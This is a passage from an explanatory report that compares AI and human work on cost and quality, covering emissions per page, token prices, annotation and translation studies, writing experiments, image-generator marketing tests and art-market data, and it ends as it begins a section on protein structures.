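For human writing, the paper assumes a speed of 300 words an hour, which a magazine article attributes to Mark Twain, so a 250-word page takes about 50 minutes. For an illustration, it divides a typical project price of $200 by a typical rate of $62.50 an hour to get 3.2 hours. It then multiplies these times by the average emissions of a US resident, which are about 15 tonnes a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour averaged over all hours, including sleep. This rate covers everything in the person's life, including flights and home heating. The paper also gives the emissions of the computer that the writer or artist uses, which allows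 a much narrower count.

| What the human side includes | Grams per page | Multiple of one query (2.2 g) | Grams per image | Multiple of one query (2.2 g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything a US resident emits in that time | 1,400 | 640 | 5,500 | 2,500 |
| Everything a resident of India emits in that time | 180 | 80 | 690 | 310 |
| A desktop computer only | 72 | 33 | 280 | 130 |
| A laptop only | 27 | 12 | 100 | 45 |

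The multiples for pages are lower than those Tomlinson and colleagues publish (1,100 for the United States and 130 for India), which imply only about 1.3 grams of AI emissions per page. Whichever figure is right, the AI's advantage changes by a factor of more than 50 depending on what the human side includes, while the AI side stays the same.

In the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, Stefan Pauliuk objects to the broad count (LCA is life-cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects). He argues that holiday travel, home heating and public services are not part of writing a page, and that the usual practice would be to count the office space the writer uses. He agrees with the direction of the result, since he also expects a machine to emit far less per page.

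Tomlinson's defence, as UC Irvine (2023) reports it, is that the AI does the job of a human collaborator, not a word processor. "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck," he said. This is a fair reason to compare the AI with a person, but it does not justify counting all of the person's emissions towards the page, because the person goes on living when the AI writes it. A client who stops hiring a freelance writer saves the fee, but the writer still heats the house. So a comparison of money should count the writer's full hourly fee, while a comparison of emissions should leave out most of what the writer emits in that hour.

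Pauliuk's other main objection concerns the acceptance rate. Tomlinson and colleagues compare one AI page with one human page and leave out revision because both kinds of text need it. Pauliuk replies that a writer's average speed over a long period already includes corrections, while the AI figure covers a single query, and users typically generate several versions and pick one. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that a minute spent typing the request would add about 30 grams to the AI page's emissions if the user's emissions were counted the same way as the writer's. This would cut the ratio of an American writer's emissions per page to the AI's from 640 to about 43. If only the laptop counts on both sides, ten attempts with a minute of typing each would emit about 28 grams, against 27 grams for a person who wrote the page unaided.

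Tomlinson and colleagues also count the writer's whole footprint but leave out that of the engineers who built the AI, and Pauliuk adds that their hardware figures omit memory, network equipment, cooling and buildings. Some research on software development has reached the opposite result. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites its author's earlier finding that language models were likely to emit about ten times more carbon dioxide than manual work on comparable tasks. It also describes the tools for estimating such emissions as very limited, especially for training and for dividing training emissions among later queries.

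## Language models: cost per token and per word

Text is the easiest AI output to price, because providers publish their prices per token. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output (the text the model writes). Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* lists the same prices for its cloud. A thousand words are about 1,333 tokens, so GPT-4 could write them for about 8 cents.

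Freelance rates vary widely with the subject, the language and the client. For illustration, suppose a writer charges 20 cents a word and a translator 12 cents, or $200 and $120 for 1,000 words. For a current comparison, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, includes GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's top model, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper one for everyday work.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 1,000 words | Times cheaper than the writer | Times cheaper than the translator |
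|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $60 | 8 cents | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | $40 | 5.3 cents | 3,750 | 2,250 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (2026) | $10 | 1.3 cents | 15,000 | 9,000 |

The human rates hardly matter to the result, since halving them would still leave GPT-4 750 times cheaper than the translator. (The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster than the price of OpenAI's top model, as "Is AI getting cheaper relative to people?" explains.)

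The price of a token is a poor guide to the quality of the text. On OpenAI's *Pricing* list from September 2026, GPT-4 still cost $60 per million output tokens, while GPT-5, a much stronger model, cost $10. Prices for text output on that list ran from $0.40 to $600 per million tokens, so 1,000 words cost from a twentieth of a cent to 80 cents. Astra customers pay 40 percent less than the standard rate if they can wait up to eight hours for an answer, and three times the standard rate for the fastest service, so the same 1,000 words can cost 3 cents or 16 cents.

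### From tokens to an hourly wage

The Reddit post *Price of ChatGPT's API vs Human* (TotalPositivity, 2023) converted token prices into an hourly wage to compare them with human pay. It appeared on 2 March 2023, just after OpenAI began selling access to the model behind ChatGPT at 500,000 tokens per dollar. The post assumed that a person thinks at 800 words a minute, 40 hours a week, all year. That makes about 132 million tokens a year, which would cost $264, or 13 cents an hour. For a world workforce of 3.32 billion people, the bill would be about $882 billion a year, which TotalPositivity concluded could now buy "an intellectual workforce the size of the entire planetary economy".

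Another version of the calculation uses the speed of speech, roughly 130 words a minute. In an hour, a person talking at that speed says 7,800 words, or 10,400 tokens. That much output cost about 62 cents at GPT-4's launch price and costs about 42 cents at Astra's.

The wage depends mostly on the assumed human speed. At the 300 words an hour that Tomlinson and colleagues assumed for a writer, GPT-4 cost 2.4 cents an hour. At TotalPositivity's 800 words a minute, or 48,000 an hour, it cost $3.84, which is 160 times as much for the same model at the same price per word. TotalPositivity said the higher figure came from "some quick googling".

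An online commenter used the speech version to ask what a human-level successor to GPT-4 might cost. If such a model cost 300 times as much to run per token, an hour of its speech would cost about $187, more than most people earn in an hour. But the factor of 300 came from a guess about how much more a company would spend on training, and part of that spending would go to extra data, which doesn't make the finished model more expensive to run. If the increase were split evenly between a bigger model and more data, the running cost would rise about 17-fold, to about $11 an hour. A future human-level AI could therefore cost more or less than the $25 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose as their threshold.

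OpenAI's GPT-Live voice model now provides a real price to check the conversion against. It costs 5 cents a minute while active, or $3 an hour. This is far below a minimum wage in the United States, but about five times the 62 cents an hour that the calculation gives for GPT-4.

### What the wage conversion leaves out

The conversion counts only the cost of output, and in many jobs the input accounts for more of the bill. An hour of speech exceeded the roughly 8,000-token limit of the cheaper version of GPT-4, so a customer would have needed the 32,000-token version, at twice the price. As with coding agents, the software also resends the whole conversation each time the model replies. If GPT-4 had produced the hour's 10,400 tokens in 20 equal replies, resending its earlier replies would have added nearly 99,000 input tokens. The hour would have cost $1.25 for output and $5.93 for input,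 about $7.20 in total, not counting anything the other person said.

OpenAI has since made this much cheaper by storing earlier input and charging a twentieth of the normal input price to reuse it. With Astra, the same hour would cost about 55 cents. The discount applies only to text the model has already processed, so asking Astra for a 300-word summary of a new 75,000-word document costs about 80 cents for the document and 1.6 cents for the summary. OpenAI also charges a cent per web search and bills for the text the search finds.

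Many current models also reason in text before they answer. Providers generally charge for this reasoning as output, even when the customer can't see it. If Astra wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-word article, the article's price would rise from 5.3 cents to about 45 cents.

Harder tasks use far more tokens. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Astra cost $4.00 per problem on a broad set of difficult problems used by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That would pay for 100,000 output tokens, or 75,000 words, although some of the money went on input. The previous version of Astra cost $6.24 per problem, so the cost per problem fell by 36 percent, while the price per token fell by only 20 percent. OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to shorter output, and it also cut the price of stored input by 60 percent. According to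 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model beat the old one on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost, a much larger drop than in the price per token, though this is the company's own claim.

Discarded drafts add little to token costs, since ten drafts of a 1,000-word text from GPT-4 cost 80 cents. As with other AI output, review costs far more. An editor who earns $30 an hour and reads 250 words a minute takes four minutes to read each draft, which costs $2, or 25 times the cost of generating it.

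The biggest problem with the conversion is that employers rarely pay people for words as such. A client who pays a lawyer for an hour's advice wants the advice to be right, and would usually prefer it in fewer words. TotalPositivity partly conceded this by describing ChatGPT as an "apprentice" that was good at some specific tasks, horrible at others, and unfit to rewire a house or remove a kidney. Yet in the calculation, each ChatGPT token was worth as much as a token of anyone's thought.

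A few jobs do have a price per unit of text. Researchers pay people for each label they attach to a document, and clients commonly pay translators and some writers by the word. For these jobs, cost per unit is a fair way to compare AI with people if the AI's output is as good.

### Labelling text

Researchers who study thousands of tweets may pay people to label each one, for instance by whether it supports or opposes a law. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared labels from trained students, crowd workers and ChatGPT on 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media platforms moderate users' posts. The students were three political scientists in training whom the researchers had taught to do the task, and their labels counted as correct. The crowd workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online task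 marketplace. They had to be in the United States and have Amazon's "Masters" rating and an approval rate above 90 percent. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, got the same instructions as the people and no worked examples.

The tasks ranged from separating relevant and irrelevant tweets to choosing among fourteen ways of framing an issue. On average, ChatGPT agreed with the students about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. A ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about thirty times less than a crowd worker's label, which implies that the crowd worker's cost about 9 cents. Labelling all 6,183 texts once for a single task would cost under $19 with ChatGPT and about $560 on Mechanical Turk.

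This is some of the best evidence from 2023 for the cost claim, since ChatGPT did the same work as people, and did it better for less money. But those people were crowd workers. Since "correct" meant agreeing with the students, the study could not show ChatGPT doing better than the students. ChatGPT also often disagreed with them. On the four yes-or-no relevance tasks, where random guessing would be right about half the time, its accuracy was 59, 70, 81 and 83 percent. Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy only on texts that two students had labeled the same way, which excluded many of the texts that people found hard.

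In the same study, two runs of ChatGPT agreed with each other on 91 to 97 percent of texts, depending on a setting that controls randomness. Two students agreed on 79 percent, and two crowd workers on 56 percent. This shows that ChatGPT was consistent, but it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT was right, since two runs of one model can easily make the same mistake.

Later studies found a less consistent advantage. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes two. In one, GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one of three tasks and matched them on the other two. In the other, GPT-4 labelled political tweets better than human annotators did. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* that ChatGPT's performance varied a lot even between simple yes-or-no tasks, and that a much smaller model trained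 on labelled examples generally did better.

The crowd workers in these comparisons may also have been a weak baseline, because researchers usually collect several crowd labels for each text and combine them. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) did this with 415 workers, who labelled sentence segments from 200 scientific papers. The best method of combining their labels was 81.5 percent accurate, compared with 83.6 percent for GPT-4. The combined labels thus came within about two points of a stronger model than the one that had beaten crowd workers by 25 points, although this took many paid labels per segment. Adding GPT-4's labels to the workers' raised accuracy to 87.5 percent, which suggests that they made different mistakes.

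Rating translation quality is a labelling task that is hard for everybody. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that on some rating tasks, models agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Agreement varies a lot with the language pair, subject matter and rating scheme, and is sometimes low. Models can match a human baseline more easily when people disagree among themselves.

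### Translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest that has produced a large number of human ratings of translations. The organisers commission a human translation of each test text, and for many languages annotators rate it alongside the machine translations. In the most detailed rating scheme, experts mark each error and how serious it is.

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined the expert ratings from these contests for 2022 to 2024. The human translation ranked first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three from 2024. The exception before 2024 was Chinese to English in 2023, where the human translation came twelfth out of 16. In English to German, the only pair rated in all three years, a human translation ranked first out of 13 in 2023, but the two human translations in 2024 ranked sixth and ninth out of 19.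 Going by these rankings, people were still ahead in two of the three pairs that experts rated in 2023, and machines overtook them in 2024.

The 2025 contest used harder texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, had professional annotators judge translations of news, social media posts, fiction, transcribed speech and other texts in 15 language pairs. The human translation was in the top group in only six pairs, meaning it was either the best entry or not rated clearly below it. In the other nine, at least one machine did clearly better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was the best system overall.

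This is much stronger evidence of quality parity than the text-labelling evidence, because the annotators were professionals and compared whole documents. Its weakness is that the human baseline is whichever translation the organisers obtained. Kim and colleagues found that annotators marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the human segments, depending on the language pair. Some of those errors are a matter of taste, and in the 2022 English-to-Chinese contest annotators found errors in 86 percent of the human segments but still ranked the human translation first. However, a translator with more time or a higher fee might have scored better, and the contests don't measure by how much.

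Average ratings can also hide rare but serious mistakes. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that leading systems translate badly. For each one, a contributor wrote a correct translation and a rule that any good translation must satisfy. Reviewers accepted an input only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed. One input is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine, and Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although the sentence makes clear the nurses are men. The human translator chose a different word.

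Zouhar and colleagues selected these inputs because machines fail on them, so, as they acknowledge, the collection can't show how often a typical user meets such a failure. The collection does help explain why people may distrust a tool that outscores human translators, since a single critical error can be enough to lose a user's trust. Kocmi and colleagues also found that the best systems of 2025 still had trouble with specialist terms, unusual input and grammatical gender in some languages.

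Astra would translate 1,000 words for about 6.4 cents, including 1.1 cents to read the original, while the translator would charge $120, roughly 1,900 times as much. A client who can't risk a serious error would also pay someone to revise Astra's translation. If the reviser charges 4 cents a word, the total is $40.06, about a third of the translator's price. If the client would have had the human translation revised too, the total is about a quarter of the $160 they would otherwise have paid.

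### Professional and literary writing

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases, brief reports and delicate emails, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT. The group with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time and its work scored about 18 percent higher, with weaker writers gaining the most.

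The experiment compared people who had ChatGPT with people who didn't, but it came close to comparing ChatGPT with people, because about two thirds of those who used it said they had handed in its first draft unedited. The tasks suited the model, since they took under half an hour and required no knowledge of a particular customer or company. Even so, a 40 percent saving in time makes a piece of work only about 1.7 times cheaper. Generating the text cost almost nothing, so the professional's remaining time made up nearly the whole cost.

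Literary prose is a harder test, and the result depends on how the model is prepared. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, a 2025 paper by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, compared short passages by AI models with passages by writers from top creative writing programmes, all in the style of 50 award-winning authors. The 159 readers judged the passages in pairs without knowing the source. When the models received only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages for both style and writing quality.

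The training and writing together cost a median of $81 per author, 99.7 percent less than a professional writer would typically earn, according to the paper. The saving is about 300-fold, which is smaller than the token price alone suggests because most of the $81 is a set-up cost. Readers judged only short passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI could hold their interest for a whole novel, which is what a publisher would pay a writer to do.

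## Image generators: cost per image

A single image file is less than most clients want from an illustrator, just as a short passage is less than a whole novel. The best-known price comparison, which Andreessen Horowitz published in November 2022, doesn't account for this. It put the price of an AI image at 1/10,000 of an artist's.

### The ten-thousand-fold claim

Appenzeller and colleagues used a real example, in which Appenzeller further trained an existing image model on photographs of himself for about 50 cents of computing. The model could then draw him as Captain America or put him in Paris. Each new picture took a few seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent. Dividing $10 for an hour of an artist's time by that cost gives the factor of 10,000. The article also pointed out that custom artwork usually takes days or weeks and costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. At $1,000, the ratio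 would be a million.

*What Builders Talk About When They Talk About AI*, from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives a later version of the calculation in which a graphic artist charges $100 for an hour of work, making the human-to-AI cost ratio 100,000. It argues that markets change when something gets 10,000 times better, and that a tenfold gain is not enough.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups and profits if founders build successful companies on models like these. The firm therefore has a reason to favor large ratios, and its 2022 article ends by encouraging founders, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

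The ratio leaves out the 50 cents of training. With training included, a single picture of Appenzeller costs 50.1 cents, which is only 20 times less than $10. For 100 pictures, the average falls to 0.6 cents, about 1,700 times less. The tenth of a cent is also the computing cost for someone who runs the model, and many customers pay a provider's list price instead.

### What providers charge

OpenAI began selling DALL·E 2 images to software developers in the same month as the calculation. *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that more than 3 million people were using DALL·E to make over 4 million images a day. RTInsights' *OpenAI Launches API For Text-to-Image Generator DALL-E* lists prices of 1.6 to 2 cents an image, depending on size. A year later, DALL·E 3 cost 4 cents or more an image, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s Latest API Launches*. OpenAI's *Image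 generation API* puts the next model, gpt-image-1, at roughly 2, 7 and 19 cents an image for low, medium and high quality. For GPT-Image-2.6, the current model, OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* lists a price of $30 per million output tokens and an example image of 823 tokens, which would cost about 2.5 cents.

| Image | Price | Times cheaper than a $10 artist | Times cheaper than a $100 artist |
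|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz's computing cost, 2022 | 0.1 cents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| DALL·E 2, largest size, 2022 | 2 cents | 500 | 5,000 |
| DALL·E 3, lowest price, 2023 | 4 cents | 250 | 2,500 |
| gpt-image-1, high quality, 2025 | 19 cents | 53 | 530 |
| GPT-Image-2.6, OpenAI's example, 2026 | 2.5 cents | 400 | 4,000 |

Image prices have stayed within a fairly narrow range since 2022, although the images have improved a great deal. At DALL·E 3's price, the user in the 2022 article who picks one image from a dozen would pay 48 cents for the images and spend 17 cents' worth of time. The total of 65 cents is about one-fifteenth of the artist's $10.

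Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) calculated in *The power of generative marketing* that SDXL Turbo, an open model that a firm can run on its own computers, made images for one two-hundredth of a cent each, 1/800 of DALL·E 3's cost. So a tenth of a cent was not too low a figure for the computing cost of an image. But SDXL Turbo's images did badly in the paper's tests.

### An image someone can use

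Suppose a marketing department generates 20 candidates for one illustration at 4 cents each, spending 80 cents. A designer who earns $50 an hour then spends half an hour choosing one and correcting it, perhaps by repairing a hand and matching the company's colours. That labour costs $25, about 97 percent of the $25.80 total.

The AI image costs the department almost three quarters less than the $100 an image that Hartmann and colleagues paid freelancers, but more than twice as much as an image from Andreessen Horowitz's $10 artist. The second comparison is a bit unfair, because the designer who corrects the AI image earns $50 an hour and the artist earns $10. If the designer also earned $10 an hour, the AI image would cost $5.80 in total.

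Cheaper generation hardly changes the cost of a finished image. At the 2026 price, the 20 candidates cost 49 cents, and the 31 cents saved would buy 22 seconds of the designer's time. The whole job would have to cost one cent to be 10,000 times cheaper than the freelancer's image, and a cent buys about 0.7 seconds of the designer's time. How much the AI saves therefore depends on how fussy the buyer is. A blogger who takes the first picture that looks nice pays almost nothing, but a department whose designer spends four hours on the image would have done better to hire the freelancer.

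The human cost also includes the freelancer's client's time, on top of the fee, to write the request, sort through the bids and look at the result. If that takes half an hour at $50 an hour, the human route costs $125, nearly five times as much as the AI route.

### What a commission includes

A commission usually begins with a brief explaining what the picture is for. The illustrator then sends a draft and revises it. Many jobs also need a consistent character or style across several pictures, or legible lettering. The client needs the right to use the work and often wants to stop others from using it.

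Image models are still weak at several of these. In its guide, OpenAI warns that its models can struggle to place text precisely, keep a recurring character or brand element consistent across images, and position elements exactly in a layout. Many commissions have strict requirements of this kind. A children's book needs the same rabbit on every page, and a poster needs the right date in the right place. Appenzeller and colleagues argued that AI would take over images before code because creative work often has no strict standard of correctness, but this applies better to work like a decoration for a blog post.

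Revisions have become easier because customers can now mark part of an image and ask the model to change only that part. They can also make the model plan more before it draws, which helps with dense text and complicated layouts, but OpenAI cautions that this may introduce unwanted changes. Somebody therefore has to check the whole picture after each revision. "Whole tasks: cost per completed job" covers benchmarks that use complete freelance projects, including design work.

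Generated images also raise problems with rights. In February 2023, the US Copyright Office decided that the Midjourney images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, were not the work of a human author. It limited the registration to the text and the author's selection and arrangement of the material. A company that takes its mascot straight from a prompt might therefore be unable to stop a competitor from copying it, whereas an illustrator can normally sign over the copyright to the company. Image models can also reproduce somebody else's property. Several of the models that Hartmann and colleagues tested could draw recognisable Red Bull cans and logos without any special training.

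### AI images against professional marketing images

Hartmann and colleagues ran three studies and used the same seven image models in each. Companies and hobbyists released these models between October 2023 and February 2024.

One study used 2,400 human-made marketing images, half from companies and half from ordinary users. Software turned each image into a written description, and seven models generated new images from the descriptions. Ten people on Mechanical Turk rated every image from 1 to 7 for quality and realism. Images from four of the models scored higher than the human images on quality, but the largest lead, by Adobe's Firefly 2, was 0.16 points. DALL·E 3 was 0.04 points behind the human images on quality and half a point behind on realism. Only Realistic Vision beat the human images on realism, by 0.07 points. This is decent evidence that the best models of early 2024 matched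 humans on quality for single marketing images. However, the users' half of the human images probably included a lot of amateur work, and the models worked from descriptions of pictures that people had already thought up.

The second study removed that advantage by giving freelancers and models the same four briefs, all for Red Bull. Hartmann and colleagues advertised the jobs on Freelancer.com, waited for more than 50 bids on each, and chose well-rated people who promised in writing not to use generative AI. Three freelancers made the four human-made images. About 1,600 people each saw one image and rated it on ten measures.

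DALL·E 3 scored clearly higher than the freelancers on five of the ten measures, including quality, creativity and how well the image matched the brief. There was no clear difference on the other five, including whether people wanted to buy the product. The weakest models scored lower than the freelancers on most measures.

The human baseline in this study is only four pictures. One freelancer drew a lime-flavoured can when the brief asked for mint, and another delivered an illustration when the brief asked for a photorealistic selfie. Hartmann and colleagues did not ask for corrections, because they wanted one attempt from each side, and they note, correctly, that the models could have made revisions much faster. But a client who had paid $100 would have had the lime can corrected, so the study's comparison of first drafts covers only part of what a client buys from a freelancer.

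The third study was a field test, and its results are harder to dispute because it measured whether people clicked. An online marketing expert bought a $9 stock photo of two hands holding puzzle pieces at sunset to advertise marketing courses on Meta's platforms. The seven models generated their own versions from a software-generated description of the photo. Over a few days, the ads appeared about 173,000 times and got 907 clicks.

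DALL·E 3's image got 133 clicks from 16,579 appearances, a click-through rate of 0.80 percent. That was about 50 percent higher than the stock photo in the same campaign, which got 98 clicks from 18,531 appearances, or 0.53 percent. Testing seven models made it more likely that one would do well by chance, but the gap is too large for chance to be a good explanation. Midjourney and Meta's Imagine scored 0.54 percent, about the same as the photo, and the other four models scored between 0.40 and 0.51 percent.

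The field test also shows how little the price of an image can matter. Each ad had a budget of about $50. The stock ad cost 60 cents a click, including $9 for the photo. SDXL Turbo's image was practically free, but its ad got only 81 clicks and so cost 62 cents a click. DALL·E 3's ad cost 38 cents a click, 22 cents less than the stock ad. About 13 cents of that difference came from the extra clicks and 9 cents from not having to buy the photo, though the $9 would matter much less in a bigger campaign. The expert still supplied the idea for the picture, since all seven models worked from a description of the photo the expert had chosen.

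### Newer tests and the effect of labels

A more recent experiment by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura compared AI with a professional designer in Instagram advertising. *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) is a summary from INFORMS, the association that published the work. The researchers built a system that generates background images for an outdoor-activities company, tests them on real users and uses the results to choose which images to try next. People checked the images against the company's brand standards.

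The system's ads had an average click-through rate of 0.98 percent, compared with 0.65 percent for the designer's and 0.78 percent for images that another AI had optimised only for looks. More than half of the system's lead over the designer came from information about what people click on, and the rest from more attractive pictures. A designer who could also test many versions on live users might have done better. Eighteen months later, without any retraining, the system's ads had a rate of 3.38 percent, against 3.24 percent for the company's new human-designed campaign, so its lead had shrunk from about 50 percent to about 4 percent.

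Viewers also react to whether they think an image is AI-made. *AI in disguise* (2025) reports that display ads with AI images got more clicks than ads with human images, but only when the AI images did not look like AI. Strong colour saturation was one of the features that made them look like AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes another study in which AI-made ads performed well, but their performance fell sharply when the researchers labelled them as AI-generated. The EU's AI Act requires clear markings on some AI content, so an advertiser there might get a cheap, attractive image but lose part of the benefit because of the label.

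### Telling AI art from human art

*How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, published on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a 2024 test in which about 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures and guessed which ones AI had made. The human pictures included works by Gauguin and Basquiat. The median score was 60 percent, while random guessing would score 50 percent. Professional artists averaged 66 percent, and those who hated AI art averaged 68 percent. Five people got 49 of the 50 right.

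Participants also picked their favourite picture. The two most popular were AI-generated, as were six of the top ten. Even among the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art, the two most popular pictures were AI-generated.

Alexander disclosed that he threw out AI submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided human pictures with text or complicated poses, which would have been easy to recognise as human. He also left out most images in DALL·E's familiar house style. The test therefore measures how good AI pictures are after a careful person has selected them. It doesn't measure the acceptance rate (how many images the AI artists discarded for each one Alexander used) or how long the artists spent.

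A friend of Alexander's who makes digital art did very well on an early version. She complained that one AI picture of a ruined gateway had lots of detail with no logic to it, such as ornaments that did not look like worn-down versions of anything. She said that human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be. People who look closely for a living may thus see a difference in quality that the median participant misses. This difference may matter to an art director but probably won't matter to a blogger.

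The economist Scott Sumner made a different objection in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*. He pointed out that experts have sometimes mistaken lesser works by Rembrandt's pupils for Rembrandt's own, and that Han van Meegeren's forgeries fooled experts into thinking Vermeer had painted them. Few people would conclude that van Meegeren was as good as Vermeer, and his fakes now look inferior even to Vermeer's weaker paintings. When a viewer can't tell two pictures apart, it shows that the pictures looked similar to that viewer on that day. The painters may still differ a lot in what else they could paint, and van Meegeren was working in a style that Vermeer had already invented.

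### What buyers did

Sales data avoid some of these problems, because buyers spend their own money on images they mean to use. In December 2022, a marketplace with nearly 500 million images and videos began accepting AI images, as long as sellers labelled them. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, describes a study of the change by Samuel Goldberg of Stanford and H. Tai Lam of the University of California, Los Angeles. The marketplace did not allow AI images that referred to brands, and it kept AI images out of its mainly editorial markets, so Goldberg and Lam could compare markets with and without them.

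Where the marketplace allowed AI images, sellers added 78 percent more images a month than elsewhere, and total sales rose 39 percent. Purchases of images made without AI fell, and the number of artists who did not use AI dropped 23 percent. Goldberg and Lam conclude that AI images are substitutes for human ones. The average quality of the non-AI images rose, and Goldberg thinks the artists who left were probably the weaker ones. Buyers knew which images were AI-made, so their purchases are stronger evidence of demand than a blind test would be.

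Prices for custom work also fell. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) uses data from China's leading platform for commissioned art, where the unexpected leak of an image model made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce than pictures in other styles. Compared with other styles, average prices for anime art fell by 64 percent, while orders rose by 121 percent and revenue by 56 percent. These figures can't all be simple totals, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36 percent of the price would bring in about 20 percent less revenue. They may be averages over different groups of sellers or orders, so the drop in prices is easier to trust than the gain in revenue. Artists already on the platform kept most of the market, which suggests that many of them used the new tools.

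Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that job posts for image creation on a large Western freelance platform fell by 17 percent after the new image generators came out. That is a significant loss for illustrators, though most of the posts remained.

These studies show that many buyers accept AI images in place of human ones. They don't show that the AI images are better, because buyers choose on price as well as quality. Suppose a freelancer's picture is worth $130 to a client and costs $100, while an AI picture is worth $70 and costs $26. The client gains $30 by hiring the freelancer and $44 by using the AI, so the client chooses the AI even though its picture is worth little more than half as much to them. If the freelancer cuts the fee to $80, the client gains $50 by hiring the freelancer and goes back. If many artists had to choose between cutting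 their fees and losing work, we would expect prices to fall, as they did on the Chinese platform.

Part of the growth in sales probably also comes from people who would never have hired an illustrator. A teacher who would pay $5 for a picture on a worksheet adds a sale when AI images arrive, without taking one from an illustrator.

Stock photos took work from freelancers long before AI did. A client who buys a $9 photo instead of commissioning a freelancer for $100 has decided that an existing picture is good enough for the job, not that the stock photographer is the better artist. The same client may still hire the freelancer for a set of twelve matching illustrations.

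## Protein-structure tools: cost per structure

Before AlphaFold, a biologist who wanted a reliable protein structure usually needed a laboratory experiment that took months or years. AlphaFold is far cheaper, but the experiment is a measurement, and nobody can work out a protein's shape by hand with useful accuracy. It is therefore less clear which people AlphaFold has surpassed than it is for AI writing or pictures, which a client could have hired a person to make.

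### What a protein structure is

Proteins are large molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. Each is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. DNA specifies their order, called the protein's *sequence*. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its shape creates a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the pocket lets the iron pick up and release oxygen. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, often in a pocket like this, so drug designers want to know the protein's exact shape.

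A protein structure is a list of positions for the protein's atoms. Biologists measure distances between atoms in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Two bonded carbon atoms sit about 1.5 Å apart, so an error of 2 Å is longer than the bond between them.

Determining a protein's structure costs much more than reading its sequence. The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, note that fewer than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of millions of protein sequences in databases have an experimental structure.

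Nearly three quarters of the experimental structures in their data come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers produce the protein in quantity, purify it and get it to form crystals, in which many copies of the molecule line up in a regular pattern. They then fire X-rays at the crystals and record how the rays scatter. The recording lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the molecule, so researchers recover it with extra experiments or, more often, borrow it from a similar structure that is already solved (molecular replacement). They can then map the protein's electrons and fit a model of the atoms into the map.

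Another 22 percent come from cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM. Researchers freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice, photograph many copies of it with an electron microscope, and use software to combine the pictures into a three-dimensional map. The method needs no crystals, but the instruments cost millions of dollars.

An attempt to determine a protein's structure experimentally can fail at any stage, for example if the protein will not crystallise. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, which Google DeepMind published with its first large set of predictions in 2021, reported that only 35 percent of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. Many of those entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

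### From a sequence to coordinates

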